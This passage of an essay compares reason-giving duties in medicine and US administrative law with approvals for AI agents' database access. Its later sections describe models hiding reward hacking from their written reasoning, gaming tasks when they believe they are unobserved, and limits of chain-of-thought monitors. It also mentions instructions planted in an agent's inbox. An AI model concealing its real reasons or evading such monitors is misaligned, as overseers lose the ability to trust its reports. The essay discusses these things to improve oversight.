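The request for a reason also has to come at a sensible moment. The antibiotic prompt appeared when a prescription seemed to go against the guidelines, and the software withheld it for patients with certain chronic conditions that might justify an exception. Doctors in the Saudi hospitals saw about three alerts for every drug they ordered for an inpatient, and most of those alerts were probably not worth acting on. But even after the Boston hospitals had removed many unimportant alerts, the researchers judged about a third of the sampled overrides to be inappropriate.

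### Approval prompts for AI agents

The prompts that many AI agents show before they run a command or change a file resemble the drug alerts more than the antibiotic prompts. They can arrive many times an hour, the person wants the work to continue, and most of the requests are probably harmless. If a company required a typed reason at every prompt, it would probably collect many entries like "ok" and "CCCC".

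A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, since the agent's requests may be sensible. The Saudi hospitals' very high override rate included both harmless and dangerous overrides. Doctors distinguished somewhat between alerts, overriding about half of those labeled as new drug allergies but 95% of the duplicate-drug warnings. Yet the pharmacists judged fewer than half of the new-allergy overrides they sampled to be appropriate.

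To learn anything from approval rates, a company would have to do what the pharmacists did: check whether each approval in a sample was right, and look separately at the rare kinds of request that could do serious damage. Those requests need a separate look because a single average would mostly describe the harmless ones.

A grant is a better place to require a written reason, because it covers days or weeks of an agent's work and the manager knows who will review it. These conditions are much closer to those in which having to write a reason changed what doctors and police officers did.

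The size of the effect may be quite different, though. The clinicians in the antibiotic trial were volunteers whose practices received money for taking part, and they had an established guideline to follow. Managers who have to write a reason will feel the same kind of pressure only if there is a rule they would be uncomfortable breaking. A company that wants that pressure therefore needs its own standard, for instance that agents work on copies unless there is a specific reason to use live data.

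### Two kinds of reason at the hotel company

Having to give reasons may have improved Tom Bakker's grant without anyone else knowing. Suppose he first meant to lend the coding agent his own administrator login, which also gives access to the guests' payment details. When he tries to explain why changing arrival times requires payment details, he can't, so he asks for a login limited to the reservations database. The security team sees only the narrower request. The broader grant leaves no record, just as there is no record of the police stops that officers decided not to make.

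Writing down his reasons did not correct all of Bakker's mistakes. He still asked for fourteen days of write access when his reasons covered only two, and it takes another reader to catch that sort of mistake.

The approvals for deleting tables are more likely to turn out like the drug alerts. Suppose the old layout leaves 40 tables behind, and on the ninth day the agent starts asking permission to delete them, with a separate request for each table. For the first few, the engineer finds out which program used to read the table and writes down when it stopped. Nobody comments on these notes, and nothing goes wrong. By the twentieth request the engineer is writing "no longer used", which has been true every time so far. Request 31 is for the table of room assignments. The engineer approves it with the same three words, the agent deletes the table, and the hotels can no longer check anyone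 in.

The company could look for this kind of boilerplate as Fagan and Geller did, by comparing the stated reasons with the facts. If the database records when a program last read each table, an auditor can check whether the engineer wrote "no longer used" as often for tables in daily use as for tables that no program had read in months.

The same log could have reduced the number of prompts. The engineer could have approved the untouched tables as a group and written a separate reason only for those that a program had read in the past month. If there were three of those, the room assignments would have been one of three requests instead of one of 40.

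## What reason-giving costs

If the engineer had spent four minutes writing a proper reason for each of the 40 tables, the approvals would have taken two hours and 40 minutes. The hotel company can spare that time for one migration, but perhaps not for every permission its agents need. American lawyers have argued since about 1990 over whether federal agencies' duty to explain their decisions is too burdensome.

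### The ossification thesis

Many administrative lawyers believe that this duty has made agencies slow to regulate, or unwilling to try. They call the problem "ossification", the medical term for tissue hardening into bone. E. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), used the word at a conference in 1990, and a 1992 article by Thomas McGarity made it famous. Yackee and Yackee, in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), draw four predictions from this literature: agencies will issue fewer regulations, take longer over each one, abandon more proposals, and turn to press releases, policy statements and other informal means that don't require public comment.

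According to the thesis, the delay comes mostly from hard-look review, which leads agencies to answer every possible objection in advance. The White House and Congress also impose requirements, such as cost-benefit analysis, which McGarity thought could cost more than $2 million for a single rule. Some of the delay would therefore remain even if courts required no reasons.

The best-known example of an agency changing its methods is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which lost the seatbelt case. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst found that it had lost six of twelve court cases over its safety rules but only one over a recall. It largely stopped writing new rules and ordered recalls instead, so it dealt with dangerous cars after people had bought them.

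### How a "concise general statement" grew

In 1959 the National Park Service changed a regulation for Zion and Bryce Canyon national parks. Its whole response to the public was that it had considered "all relevant matters presented", so a reader couldn't tell whether anyone had presented any. In 1986 it limited signs and structures in Lafayette Park, opposite the White House, and wrote nearly 6,000 words answering comments and about 6,000 more on the rule's history and justification. Yackee and Yackee counted the words in all the Park Service's final rules from 1950 to 1990. The average rule had 849 words through 1975 and 4,014 afterwards.

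The Administrative Procedure Act still requires only a "concise general statement". But Pierce (2012) reports in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* that as early as 1968 a federal appeals court warned agencies not to take those words literally. Courts also began to reject proposals that didn't foreshadow the final rule or identify the studies behind it, so agencies had to do more of the work before publishing a proposal.

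The EPA's explanations have grown much longer since its one-page explanation of 1971, as its limit on fine particles in the air shows. In June 2021 the agency announced that it would reconsider the limit, which it had left unchanged six months earlier. It published the new limit two years and nine months later, in March 2024, lowering the permitted annual average from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic meter. It received nearly 700,000 written comments and heard more than 300 speakers at a public hearing (EPA, 2024). *Reconsideration of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (EPA, 2024) fills 205 pages, of which about 179 are preamble and references. *Response to Comments* (EPA, 2024) adds another 158 pages.

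Caputo uses this rule to illustrate what he calls the "scrutability tax", the delay, expense and defensive paperwork that government takes on by staying open to inspection. He describes the rule as three years' work to change one number, which is slightly unfair because in the same document the EPA also revised the rules for monitoring air and explained why it left five other particle limits alone. The agency also did not have to write 700,000 answers, because courts require a response only to comments that matter, and agencies answer similar ones together. Staff at the Interior Department told Yackee and Yackee that a proposal to protect polar bears drew more than 600,000 comments, few of which were more than form letters.

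Still, the reason for the number is short. Most of the EPA's scientific advisers recommended a limit between 8 and 10, and a minority preferred 10 to 11. The head of the agency chose 9 because he thought it gave most weight to the strongest evidence while allowing for the uncertainties. The agency probably wrote much of the remaining text in case somebody sued, and that text gave the limit little protection from politics. EPA's *National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS) for PM* page records that in March 2025, under a new president, the agency announced a "path forward" on the standard to help manufacturers and small businesses.

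### Have agencies slowed down?

We can't tell from one rule what happens to the thousands of others. Jason Webb Yackee, a law professor, and Susan Webb Yackee, a political scientist, have tested the ossification thesis three times.

In *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, Yackee and Yackee (2010) used data on all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 to test whether extra steps, such as White House review, delayed rules. Rules that had to go through these steps generally didn't take longer to finish than other rules. Some seemed to finish faster, though this advantage faded or even reversed as a proposal aged. The steps themselves probably didn't speed up the rules. Agencies may work on these rules first because Congress and the president tend to care about them.

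Those data begin after the supposed hardening of the 1970s, so the 2012 study went back further. It covered 2,718 final rules that the Interior Department issued between 1950 and 1990, on subjects from grazing and mining to endangered species.

| Interior Department | Up to 1975 | From 1976 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final rules per year (from 1955) | 62 | 94 |
| Proposals that became final rules | 89% | 88% |
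| Finished within 200 days of the proposal | about 80% | about 40% |
| Finished within a year of the proposal | about 90% | about 65% |

The department therefore kept regulating and rarely abandoned a proposal, but it slowed down. Yackee and Yackee call the slowdown their strongest evidence of a change. They doubt that it was harmful, since most rules still took less than a year and only 17 took five years or more. The public waited longer but also got a real explanation.

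The growth in the number of rules is weaker evidence against ossification than it looks. The Fish and Wildlife Service accounts for almost nine-tenths of it, largely because the Endangered Species Act of 1973 gave it a great deal of new work. Comparing two periods also can't test McGarity's claim. In a related objection, he told the two researchers over dinner that he claims rulemaking is worse than it should be, not worse than it was.

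They also found little sign that the department had switched to informal methods. It didn't issue more press releases, orders or regulations without public comment after 1975. None of the 11 officials they interviewed thought that informal statements could replace regulations, mainly because courts give regulations more weight. But a search of published documents would miss anything people left unpublished to avoid scrutiny.

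For the third test, Yackee and Yackee (2024), in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, surveyed 1,460 agency leaders across all 50 states. The answers suggest that state agencies issue many rules and issue them quickly. However, the leaders were describing their own agencies' work, and few managers think of their own office as slow, so the answers may overstate the agencies' speed.

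Pierce raises three objections to the 2012 study. First, it measured time from the date the department published a proposal, although much of the work comes earlier. He cites a study of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution, in which the agency spent an average of four years preparing the proposal and another year and a half finishing the rule. Second, he thinks the 2012 study covered the wrong rules, because the ossification thesis is about the hundred or so rules a year with high economic stakes, and nobody claims that routine hunting regulations are ossified. Third, he rejects 1975 as a dividing line, because courts had been making rulemaking harder since the 1960s and the Supreme Court removed some of the obstacles in 1973 and 1978.

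The objection about the missing years is convincing, but Pierce takes it too far when he applies the EPA's ratio to the Interior Department and suggests that most of that department's rules actually took six to eight years. Standards for toxic chemicals need far more research than most rules about parks. Pierce also concedes that nobody had systematically studied a large number of high-stakes rules, so his case rests mainly on individual examples. The 2010 study found that economically significant rules were no more likely to be late than other rules, though this comparison also counted only the time after the proposal.

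| Data | What they can show | What they can't show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal rules, 1983–2006 | Whether extra steps delay a rule once an agency has proposed it | How fast agencies worked before the 1970s |
| Interior Department rules, 1950–1990 | How the number, completion and speed of ordinary rules changed | Work before the proposal, and rules that officials never attempted |
| Survey of state officials, 2024 | How agency leaders see their own speed | Whether their files agree |
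| 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution | How long one demanding kind of rule takes from start to finish | How much of that time went into explaining it |

Pierce suggests using the deadlines Congress sets to judge whether an agency takes too long. By one count, the EPA met only 17% of 328 deadlines under the Clean Air Act, but Congress sometimes sets deadlines that no agency could meet.

His most useful comparison is with steamboats. Their boilers often exploded in the mid-nineteenth century, and in 1852 Congress gave a board of inspectors the power to regulate them. Within five years, the board had cut explosions by 80%. Courts couldn't review its decisions, and the only procedure Congress imposed was that the board state its reasons for every action. A regulator that has to give reasons can evidently still act quickly, at least when nobody can use a gap in those reasons to overturn its decisions.

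Few people will hire lawyers to challenge the wording of an AI system's request for a login, so a company can impose the steamboat inspectors' duty to state reasons without having to write anything like the EPA's 158 pages of replies. It will lose that advantage if its reviewers return requests over unimportant gaps. Delay isn't always a loss, as Pierce himself later argued in defending hard-look review.

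### Environmental impact statements

The environmental impact statement is a closer comparison for a permission than a regulation is. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, a federal agency must write one before it takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, which can include approving somebody else's mine, pipeline or railroad. The statement describes the likely effects and the alternatives. The agency can still approve a harmful project, as long as it has examined the harm first. The statement is a written justification that comes before an approval and stays on file, much like the record a grantor would write.

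Environmental impact statements also take years to complete and run to hundreds of pages. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality, which oversees the process, published figures in 2020. For 1,276 statements that led to decisions between 2010 and 2018, the average time from the first public notice to the decision was four and a half years, and the median was three and a half. Final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages, with a median of 447. The council's regulations had advised since 1978 that statements should normally be under 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex projects. In 2023 Congress wrote similar page limits into law, not counting appendices, and set a two-year deadline.

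Projects spend some of those years waiting for money, for other permits and for developers to change their plans. But the agencies exceeded the recommended length so regularly that the advice clearly had little effect as long as courts could cancel an approval over an omission from a statement.

The Supreme Court addressed that problem in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A group of Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railroad to connect the oil fields of the Uinta Basin to the national network. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railroads, wrote an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages and approved the line. A Colorado county and several environmental groups sued. An appeals court vacated the approval, partly because the board hadn't fully analyzed the extra oil drilling the railroad would encourage in Utah or the refining of that oil on the Gulf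 Coast.

All eight justices who took part sided with the board. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, called the statute "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". The board didn't have to study the effects of drilling and refining because these were separate projects that it didn't regulate. Kavanaugh wrote that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable choices about how far to trace a project's effects and in how much detail. He thought strict review had led agencies to write ever longer statements in the hope of surviving a lawsuit. He added that courts needn't overturn a project's approval because of a gap in the statement, unless there is reason to think the agency might have decided differently after filling it.

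The other three justices agreed with the result on a narrower ground. Justice Sonia Sotomayor explained that the board couldn't lawfully have rejected the railroad over what other companies would do with the oil, so it didn't need to study the resulting harms.

Caputo sees the case as part of a wider effort by the Court to simplify government. Kavanaugh's last point is the most useful for permissions. A security team that returns every incomplete record will get longer records. If it returns only those whose gaps could change the decision, grantors have less reason to pad them. The gap in Tom Bakker's trial could have changed the decision, because a test on later reservations could have shown that the conversion program didn't work. A reviewer should be stricter than a court about doubtful omissions, though, because an agent can act on a permission much faster than a company can build a railroad.

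### The arithmetic for AI agents

Suppose, for illustration, that a company grants 200 permissions to AI agents every working day, and each stated reason takes four minutes to write. Writing the reasons takes 800 minutes, or about 13 staff hours, a day. That is more than one and a half full-time jobs, not counting the time needed to read them.

| Approach | Illustrative assumptions | Staff hours a day |
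| --- | --- | --- |
| Short reason for every grant | 200 grants × 4 minutes | 13.3 |
| Short reason, read by a reviewer | 200 grants × 6 minutes | 20 |
| Full record like Bakker's for every grant | 200 grants × 2 hours | 400 |
| One reviewed justification for each class of grant | 20 classes × 10 hours, four times a year; 10 unusual grants a day × 30 minutes | 8.2 |

The third approach would occupy 50 people full time, so no company will use it for everything. The fourth takes the least staff time, and it is the only practical one in which somebody examines a reason at length. A class might be "read-only access to test data for up to a week". One person writes a justification for the whole class, another reviews it, and software then checks that each new grant fits the class. Writing and reviewing take ten hours per class, the same as 150 four-minute reasons. With 190 ordinary grants a day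 spread evenly over 20 classes, the company would recover that time in about 16 working days.

Government agencies already save work this way. The Fish and Wildlife Service used to issue separate hunting and fishing regulations for each wildlife refuge every year. It began inviting public comments on them in 1977, and by the early 1980s it had decided that repeating the process every year cost too much. It replaced the yearly regulations with a stable set tied to the states' hunting seasons. Environmental law has "categorical exclusions" for kinds of action, such as routine maintenance, that an agency has already found to have no significant effect. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in 2014 that about 95% of environmental reviews were categorical exclusions and less than 1% were full impact statements.

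This saving has two drawbacks. A justification for a class can't mention the facts of any one case, and a mistake in it affects every grant it covers. In this example, each justification would cover about 600 grants before its next renewal, whereas one manager's error in an individual reason affects one grant. Classes therefore suit permissions that really are alike. Bakker's access to the live tables depended on the booking rate, the contracts and the lack of a copying tool, which no general justification would have covered.

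Requiring reasons may still be worthwhile even if it takes thirteen hours of staff time a day. If an hour of staff time costs $90, a reason that takes four minutes costs $6, or $6,000 for a thousand grants. The requirement then pays for itself if it prevents more than $6,000 of damage per thousand grants. Preventing a single outage could easily save that much, but a thousand grants of access to test data might never cause that much harm.

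### Costs that don't appear on a time sheet

A reason that takes four minutes to write can delay the people who need the agent's work by a day if the reviewer has gone home. A manager with an urgent problem may bypass the requirement by letting the agent use an engineer's login. This is worse than granting permission without a stated reason, because the logs will attribute the agent's actions to the engineer.

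Interior Department officials kept writing regulations, despite the trouble, because courts give regulations more weight. A company could give managers a similar incentive to record their reasons. It could promise that if a grant goes wrong, it won't blame a manager who recorded an honest and sensible reason but will blame one who bypassed the process.

People also ask for more at once when each request takes effort. Bakker needed write access for two days and requested fourteen. He may not have thought about it, but a manager who must write a new record and wait for approval each time has a good reason to request the longer period. A duty to give reasons can then produce the broad permissions it was supposed to prevent. The company can weaken this incentive by making small additions easy to request. If Bakker had started with read access, he could later have requested write access to the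 tables by citing the first record and adding two sentences.

Defensive writing builds up more slowly. The security team might expect every request to discuss backup hours after the outage on the eighth day, and to include a paragraph on check-in screens after the mistake with the room assignments. Each addition is reasonable on its own, but a few years later a request to read a test database could need two pages, mostly copied from the last request. The regulations for fine particles grew in roughly this way, as agencies learned from each lawsuit what to include next time. A reviewer who adds a question to the form should probably have to remove one that no longer changes any decisions.

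A detailed record can also help an attacker. An intruder who read Bakker's would learn that deleting a table could stop hotels from checking guests in for six hours. Vague reasons would be safer to store but useless to a reviewer. The EPA faces a similar conflict in its file on the fine-particle rule, so it lists some documents in the public index but withholds their contents, for example when they contain a business's confidential information. The hotel company could let all its managers see that a grant exists, who made it and when it expires, and show the recovery times only to reviewers. It should also keep the records out of the agents' reach, since an outsider could otherwise plant instructions in an agent's inbox telling it to fetch them.

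### The bill for the migration

Suppose Bakker spent two hours on his record and the security team spent one hour checking it. He needed a trial conversion anyway, so the only other cost would have been the second trial, at about $75. With that review, the company could have found the fault that moved guests' arrival times.

For the 40 deletions, the engineer could have spent ten minutes on one reason for all 37 unused tables and ten minutes on each of the other three. This would have taken 40 minutes instead of 160 and allowed more than twice as long to think about the room assignments.

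## Pretext, and reasons written by an AI

An AI model could have drafted the engineer's reasons for all 40 deletions in seconds, saving most of the work of writing them. But a reviewer would then have to wonder whether the reasons were the engineer's own. Courts have a similar problem with human officials, who sometimes state a reason that isn't the real one, which lawyers call a pretext.

### The census citizenship question

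In 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 US census would ask every household about citizenship. Since 1950 the government had asked only some households. Ross said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. New York and other states sued because they expected many immigrant households not to respond, and an undercount could cost them federal money and possibly seats in Congress.

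In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), five justices found that Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's decision to add a citizenship question to the census passed the ordinary tests of hard-look review, because he had made a reasonable choice and explained it. The Census Bureau had recommended using existing government records instead, but neither method was perfect, and the justices held that Ross could accept the risk of a lower response rate. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that part of the ruling. He then joined the four justices who had disagreed with it in rejecting Ross's explanation, because the evidence showed that it wasn't why Ross had acted.

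That evidence was mostly about the order of events. Howe's *Court orders do-over on citizenship question in census case* reports that Ross was determined to add the question from the time he took office and told his staff to make it happen. Commerce officials looked for another agency that might request the data. Ross later asked the Attorney General directly whether the Justice Department would request it, and he adopted the Voting Rights Act rationale late in the process. Yet WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt* reported that he had told Congress under oath that he was acting "solely" on a Justice Department request from December 2017. The Justice Department had sent that request, but only after the Commerce Department "went to great lengths" to get it, according to the Court's opinion as quoted by the law firm Steptoe.

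The challengers found some of this outside the department's official record. The trial judge, Jesse Furman, had let them search there because, as he recalled in a later order in *State Of New York et al v. United States Department of Commerce*, they had made a strong preliminary showing that they would find signs of bad faith. The Supreme Court stopped them from questioning Ross but let them question a senior Justice Department official. The Court later held that Furman had allowed the search too early, but it agreed with his conclusion, as The Federalist Society notes.

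More evidence surfaced by chance when the estranged daughter of Thomas Hofeller, a Republican redistricting strategist, found his hard drives after he died. The challengers told the Court that the files showed he had helped bring about the question to give white people and Republicans an advantage in elections. The government called this a conspiracy theory. Roberts didn't rely on the files, and no system of review can depend on such chance discoveries.

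The Court sent the decision back for a better explanation. The government had to print the forms, so it soon gave up and held the census without the question.

### Why courts seldom look behind the record

Courts ordinarily apply a "presumption of regularity", the assumption that the government follows the rules and tells the truth (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, *When Government Gets It Right*). McPherson (2026) explains in *The Limits of Deference* that judges keep to the agency's record because they regard asking about an official's motives as a serious intrusion into another branch of government. They look beyond the record only after a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior".

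Justice Clarence Thomas raised a practical objection in the census case. In a dissent joined by two colleagues, he wrote that political opponents can easily accuse officials of hidden motives, and he feared "an endless morass of discovery and policy disputes". A SCOTUSblog commentary agreed that the bar should be high, because people allowed to search more testimony have more chances to find something that looks like pretext.

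Murray (2020) argues in *Reconceptualizing Pretext's Role in Administrative Law* that the Court was wrong, and that a decision should stand if the agency offers a good enough reason for it, even if that reason hides the real one. This view has some appeal for AI permissions. If the booking rate and the hotels' contracts justify Tom Bakker's grant, the hotels are no worse off even if he also had another motive.

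But a false reason leads reviewers to ask the wrong questions and misleads them about when a permission should end. Suppose Bakker's real reason for rejecting the three-week copying tool was a deadline he had promised a large customer. If the customer later agrees to wait another month, the company has time to build the tool and the agent no longer needs to work on the live tables, but nobody who reads Bakker's record would know to reconsider the permission.

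Still, Bakker's record is incomplete but not false, so it isn't the kind of pretext that led the Court to reject Ross's decision. The Court accepted that an agency may have unstated reasons as well as stated ones, and Bakker did think a copy would be out of date. The record would be a pretext if he had decided to give the agent the login before anyone ran a trial, and had then looked for figures to support that decision.

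Judges have recently become less willing to trust what the government tells them, and by March 2026 Just Security had counted 90 cases that reflected this. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), about the president's attempt to remove a governor of the Federal Reserve, Roberts repeated a line from the census case, that judges needn't show "a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free". Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court's Rejection of the "Presumption of Regularity"* takes this to mean that courts may examine even a president's motives, but it acknowledges a narrower reading, in which the Court only set a high standard for removal.

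McPherson lists three kinds of evidence that can lead a court to suspect pretext, and each has a fairly close equivalent in a company.

| Evidence in court | Equivalent for an AI permission |
| --- | --- |
| The agency departs from its usual practice without explanation | A manager whose agents normally work on copies asks for live access and doesn't say what is different |
| The record is inconsistent | The reason cites a trial that ran after the manager had already promised the agent the login |
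| Officials have said something else in public | The manager told investors that an AI would do the whole job |

A company's security team could read a manager's messages without a court order or concern about intruding on another branch of government. But managers would write less candidly if the team did this routinely. Thorlin (2021) proposes a procedure for courts that would also suit a company. Reviewers would search for more evidence only after an initial sign of bad faith. If they found a pretext, they would cancel the decision and apply stricter review to any attempt to reissue it.

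### When reasons cost nothing to write

A long, specific reason used to be some evidence that a person had thought about a decision, because it took effort to write. It was never strong evidence, since police officers and doctors used stock phrases long before they had AI, but readers can usually recognize those. A language model can write original paragraphs about booking rates, backups and rejected alternatives for a permission that nobody has spent a minute considering.

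In *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, Coglianese gives the example of asking ChatGPT whether the Environmental Protection Agency should tighten its ozone limit of 70 parts per billion. The chatbot recommended 60 and could supply plausible reasons. Coglianese thinks the agency couldn't lawfully rely on that answer alone, because it has to compare the likely effects of different limits. A more capable AI system might make that comparison, but someone who reads only its stated reasons can't tell whether it did.

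In 2025, the US DOGE Service, a unit that the Trump administration created to cut government, proposed using AI-drafted reasons to help agencies rescind half of all federal regulations by January 2026. The plan, which Ascher and Lewis discuss in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated proposal and a hundredth of a second for each public comment. At that rate, the nearly 700,000 comments on the fine-particle limit would have taken just under two hours.

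Ascher and Lewis argue that an official who approves a proposal this way hasn't deliberated and risks a ruling that the reason is "contrived", as in the census case. The two situations are similar because the conclusion comes before the reason in both. Ross wanted the question and then found a reason for it. An official who asks a model to justify dropping a rule will probably get a justification whether or not a good one exists, since models tend to go along with what a user wants. In theory, a court can disqualify an official whose mind is "unalterably closed", though Ascher and Lewis know of no case that has met this standard. An official who uses a model could word the prompt so that it rules out any other conclusion.

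They also give reasons not to exaggerate the danger. The flood of proposals hadn't arrived when they wrote, and DOGE's former general counsel has said that agencies still need human lawyers and policy experts to do substantial work. Twelve minutes would also be more than enough for read-only access to test data, though far too little for a regulation with many supporting studies.

Orbea and Froude, in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, suggest that courts should worry less when experts use AI to summarize documents or find facts with their sources, and more when it drafts the substance of a rule. Courts would also apply closer scrutiny when Congress has left the agency many value judgments to make, or when people's rights or safety are at stake. This is a sensible starting point, but a summary can shape a decision as much as a draft can, because the official may never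 learn of an important objection that it leaves out.

### Whether the official has to think

An Australian court dealt with this problem long before language models existed. In *Tickner v Chapman*, a dispute over a planned bridge to Hindmarsh Island, a minister had to consider submissions from people who wanted to protect land sacred to First Nations women, but he relied on a summary. The judges held that his staff could help him, but that he had to know what the submissions said and form his own view of them.

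*Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale 2025) applies this case to AI. Nevada planned to have a Google AI service draft rulings on unemployment benefit appeals, and expected this to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review every draft and could revise it. But a referee judged on output has a reason to sign whatever reads well. Experts quoted in the press also warned that courts can't easily correct errors in the rulings, because courts defer to the referee's findings of fact.

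One of Pasquale's objections is that a language model only predicts words and has no experience of what a refusal would do to somebody's life. The claim about prediction will persuade fewer people as models improve. His other objection is that if the law gives a decision to a particular person, that person has to think about it, even if a machine would have reached the same answer. This objection doesn't depend on how good the AI is. He accepts exceptions for simple, low-stakes matters, such as sport fishing licenses.

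American law offers less support for this duty, because its courts mainly require an explanation, and an AI can supply one. It is also hard to check whether somebody has thought about a decision. Pasquale mentions Adam Samaha's idea of "thoughtfulness audits", but Samaha himself has doubts about them. Rubber-stamping is hard to define and prove, audits cost money, and the people who could order them may not want them. Samaha also thinks rubber-stamping can be reasonable when an overworked official receives good recommendations.

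A company can run a small audit of this kind by having its security team phone a manager and ask a question that the text doesn't answer but the person who made the decision could. Anyone can forget a detail, but a manager who can't explain any of the figures has probably only signed them.

### Whether a model's stated reason is its real one

An agent that asks for its own access raises a further difficulty, because a model can give the wrong reason for what it does without anybody intending to deceive. Ross, by contrast, presumably knew why he wanted the citizenship question. Arvind Salem, in The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence*, points out that when a user asks a model to explain itself, its answer may not be the reason it actually used. He compares this with pretext because in both cases the stated reason may differ from the actual one.

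A plausible reason can be worse than an absurd one because it can hide a mistake. In one of Salem's examples, an Arkansas program for assessing disabled patients reduced an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems". People could see the mistake because the reason was absurd. A language model might have made the same cut and given a sensible-sounding explanation.

Much of the evidence about models' real reasons concerns their "chain of thought", the text that many models write while working out an answer. Researchers call this text faithful if it reflects what drives the model's behavior. METR (2025), a research group that tests AI systems, discusses a Google DeepMind study which found that the text is more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. In one experiment, a model had to solve a hard science problem while making its reasoning appear to be about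 a different science, and another model tried to detect the disguise.

This is encouraging for reasoning that an agent writes while it plans a difficult migration, but less so for a stated reason, because an agent can convert a table without writing a persuasive paragraph for the security team. The finding may also be less true of newer models. Cheng (2026) reports in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control over what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody noticed when Google released the model, because the test for this ability didn't exist yet.

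A training accident at Google shows how such text can become misleading. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small run in which a penalty for reward hacking, or taking shortcuts, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run didn't contribute to any released model.

| What Google measured | Change during training |
| --- | --- |
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
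| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone reading only the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming more honest. Cheng quotes a comparison from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) with a similar run where the penalty didn't reach the reasoning. In that run, the model kept writing about shortcuts roughly as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The exact percentages come from one small run and may not hold elsewhere. At the end, the reasoning still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts, so it remained worth reading.

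OpenAI had found the same danger in 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* summarizes its result that models under enough pressure learn to hide their intentions in their reasoning. Dragan and Popa cite the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

A company could make a similar mistake with access requests. If its security team rejects every request in which an agent admits a doubt, and the company then trains the agent on the approved requests, the agent might learn to leave out its doubts. A manager could learn to do the same by seeing colleagues' candid requests rejected.

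### Using AI to check the reasons

AI can also make reasons easier to test. Caputo expects it to let courts, Congress and the public query very large records at much lower cost. They could then examine an agency's assumptions and evidence rather than just confirm that the paperwork exists. This would weaken Thomas's objection about endless discovery, because part of the burden of discovery comes from having people read everything.

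The checker may not need to be as capable as the system it checks. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o read the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, as it worked on coding tasks. GPT-4o could detect cheating effectively, and reading the reasoning could work far better than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But this method depends on the reasoning being reasonably honest, and the Google accident shows that this can change.

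A safer checker would compare the stated reason with evidence from records that the drafting agent can't edit, such as the monitoring system's figures. It should also make different mistakes from the drafter. If the same model writes and checks a request, it may miss the same gap both times, and a different model trained on similar text might miss it too. The company can measure this by planting errors in old requests and counting how many the checker finds.

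The checker becomes less useful if managers can test unlimited drafts on it. A manager could have an AI write 50 versions, submit them all, and keep the one that passes. Passing would then show only that the wording suits the checker, so the security team should also see the rejected versions.

Even a very good checker can't find a motive that left no trace in the files it can read. In the census case, the memorandum giving Ross's reasons didn't reveal the search for a willing agency. An AI given the department's messages could have found that history quickly, but a judge would still have had to decide whether the department had to hand them over. A person also has to read the checker's findings and act on them, since a reviewer who accepts every verdict unread is just rubber-stamping the checker's work.

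### Testing the model again and again

A company can test an AI agent's stated reason by giving it the same task many times, changing one fact and seeing whether the request changes. No court could run a similar test on Ross, because it couldn't have him decide again without the Justice Department's request. If an agent says it needs the live tables because no copying tool exists, the company can tell it that one does. If the agent still asks for the live tables just as often, the missing tool probably wasn't the reason for the request.

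This method doesn't require the model to be honest about itself. Amazon discovered from its hiring model's behavior that the model marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Salem cites this case and concludes that agencies can't know what an AI has considered. Salem is right that Amazon couldn't rule out other biases, which is why the company gave up on the project. But the case supports a narrower conclusion, that tests can reveal a bad reason more easily than they can prove there isn't one.

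Repeated testing works best for tasks an AI does many times. Coglianese notes that people can check an AI's record at a narrow job against real outcomes or human decisions, but can't do this for a single decision such as a national ozone limit. He describes how DOGE staff used a model to find Veterans Administration contracts that weren't "directly supporting patient care", and it apparently marked some contracts for critical safety equipment as suitable for cancellation. The staff could have tested it first on contracts whose value the hospitals already knew. Most requests for database access are routine enough to test this way, and Caputo's deference to audit relies on similar evidence.

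The tests also have to match the real work, including the version of the model, and the model must behave the same way when it suspects it is being tested. It may not, since in experiments DeepSeek v4 Pro's beliefs about oversight affected whether it gamed its tasks.

Different motives can also produce the same behavior. In The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, warns that a model with a hidden long-term goal could act exactly like one whose only goal is to pass its tests. Schoen doubts that hidden long-term goals cause today's incidents. When an agent has a login for only two weeks, the company can mostly leave its motive undetermined and limit the damage it could do under either one. The motive matters more when an agent will keep broad access for years.

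### If the coding agent had drafted Bakker's reasons

Suppose Bakker had asked the coding agent to write his record. The draft reads better than his own would have. It states that the trial conversion produced no errors "across a representative sample of reservations", and Bakker signs it after four minutes.

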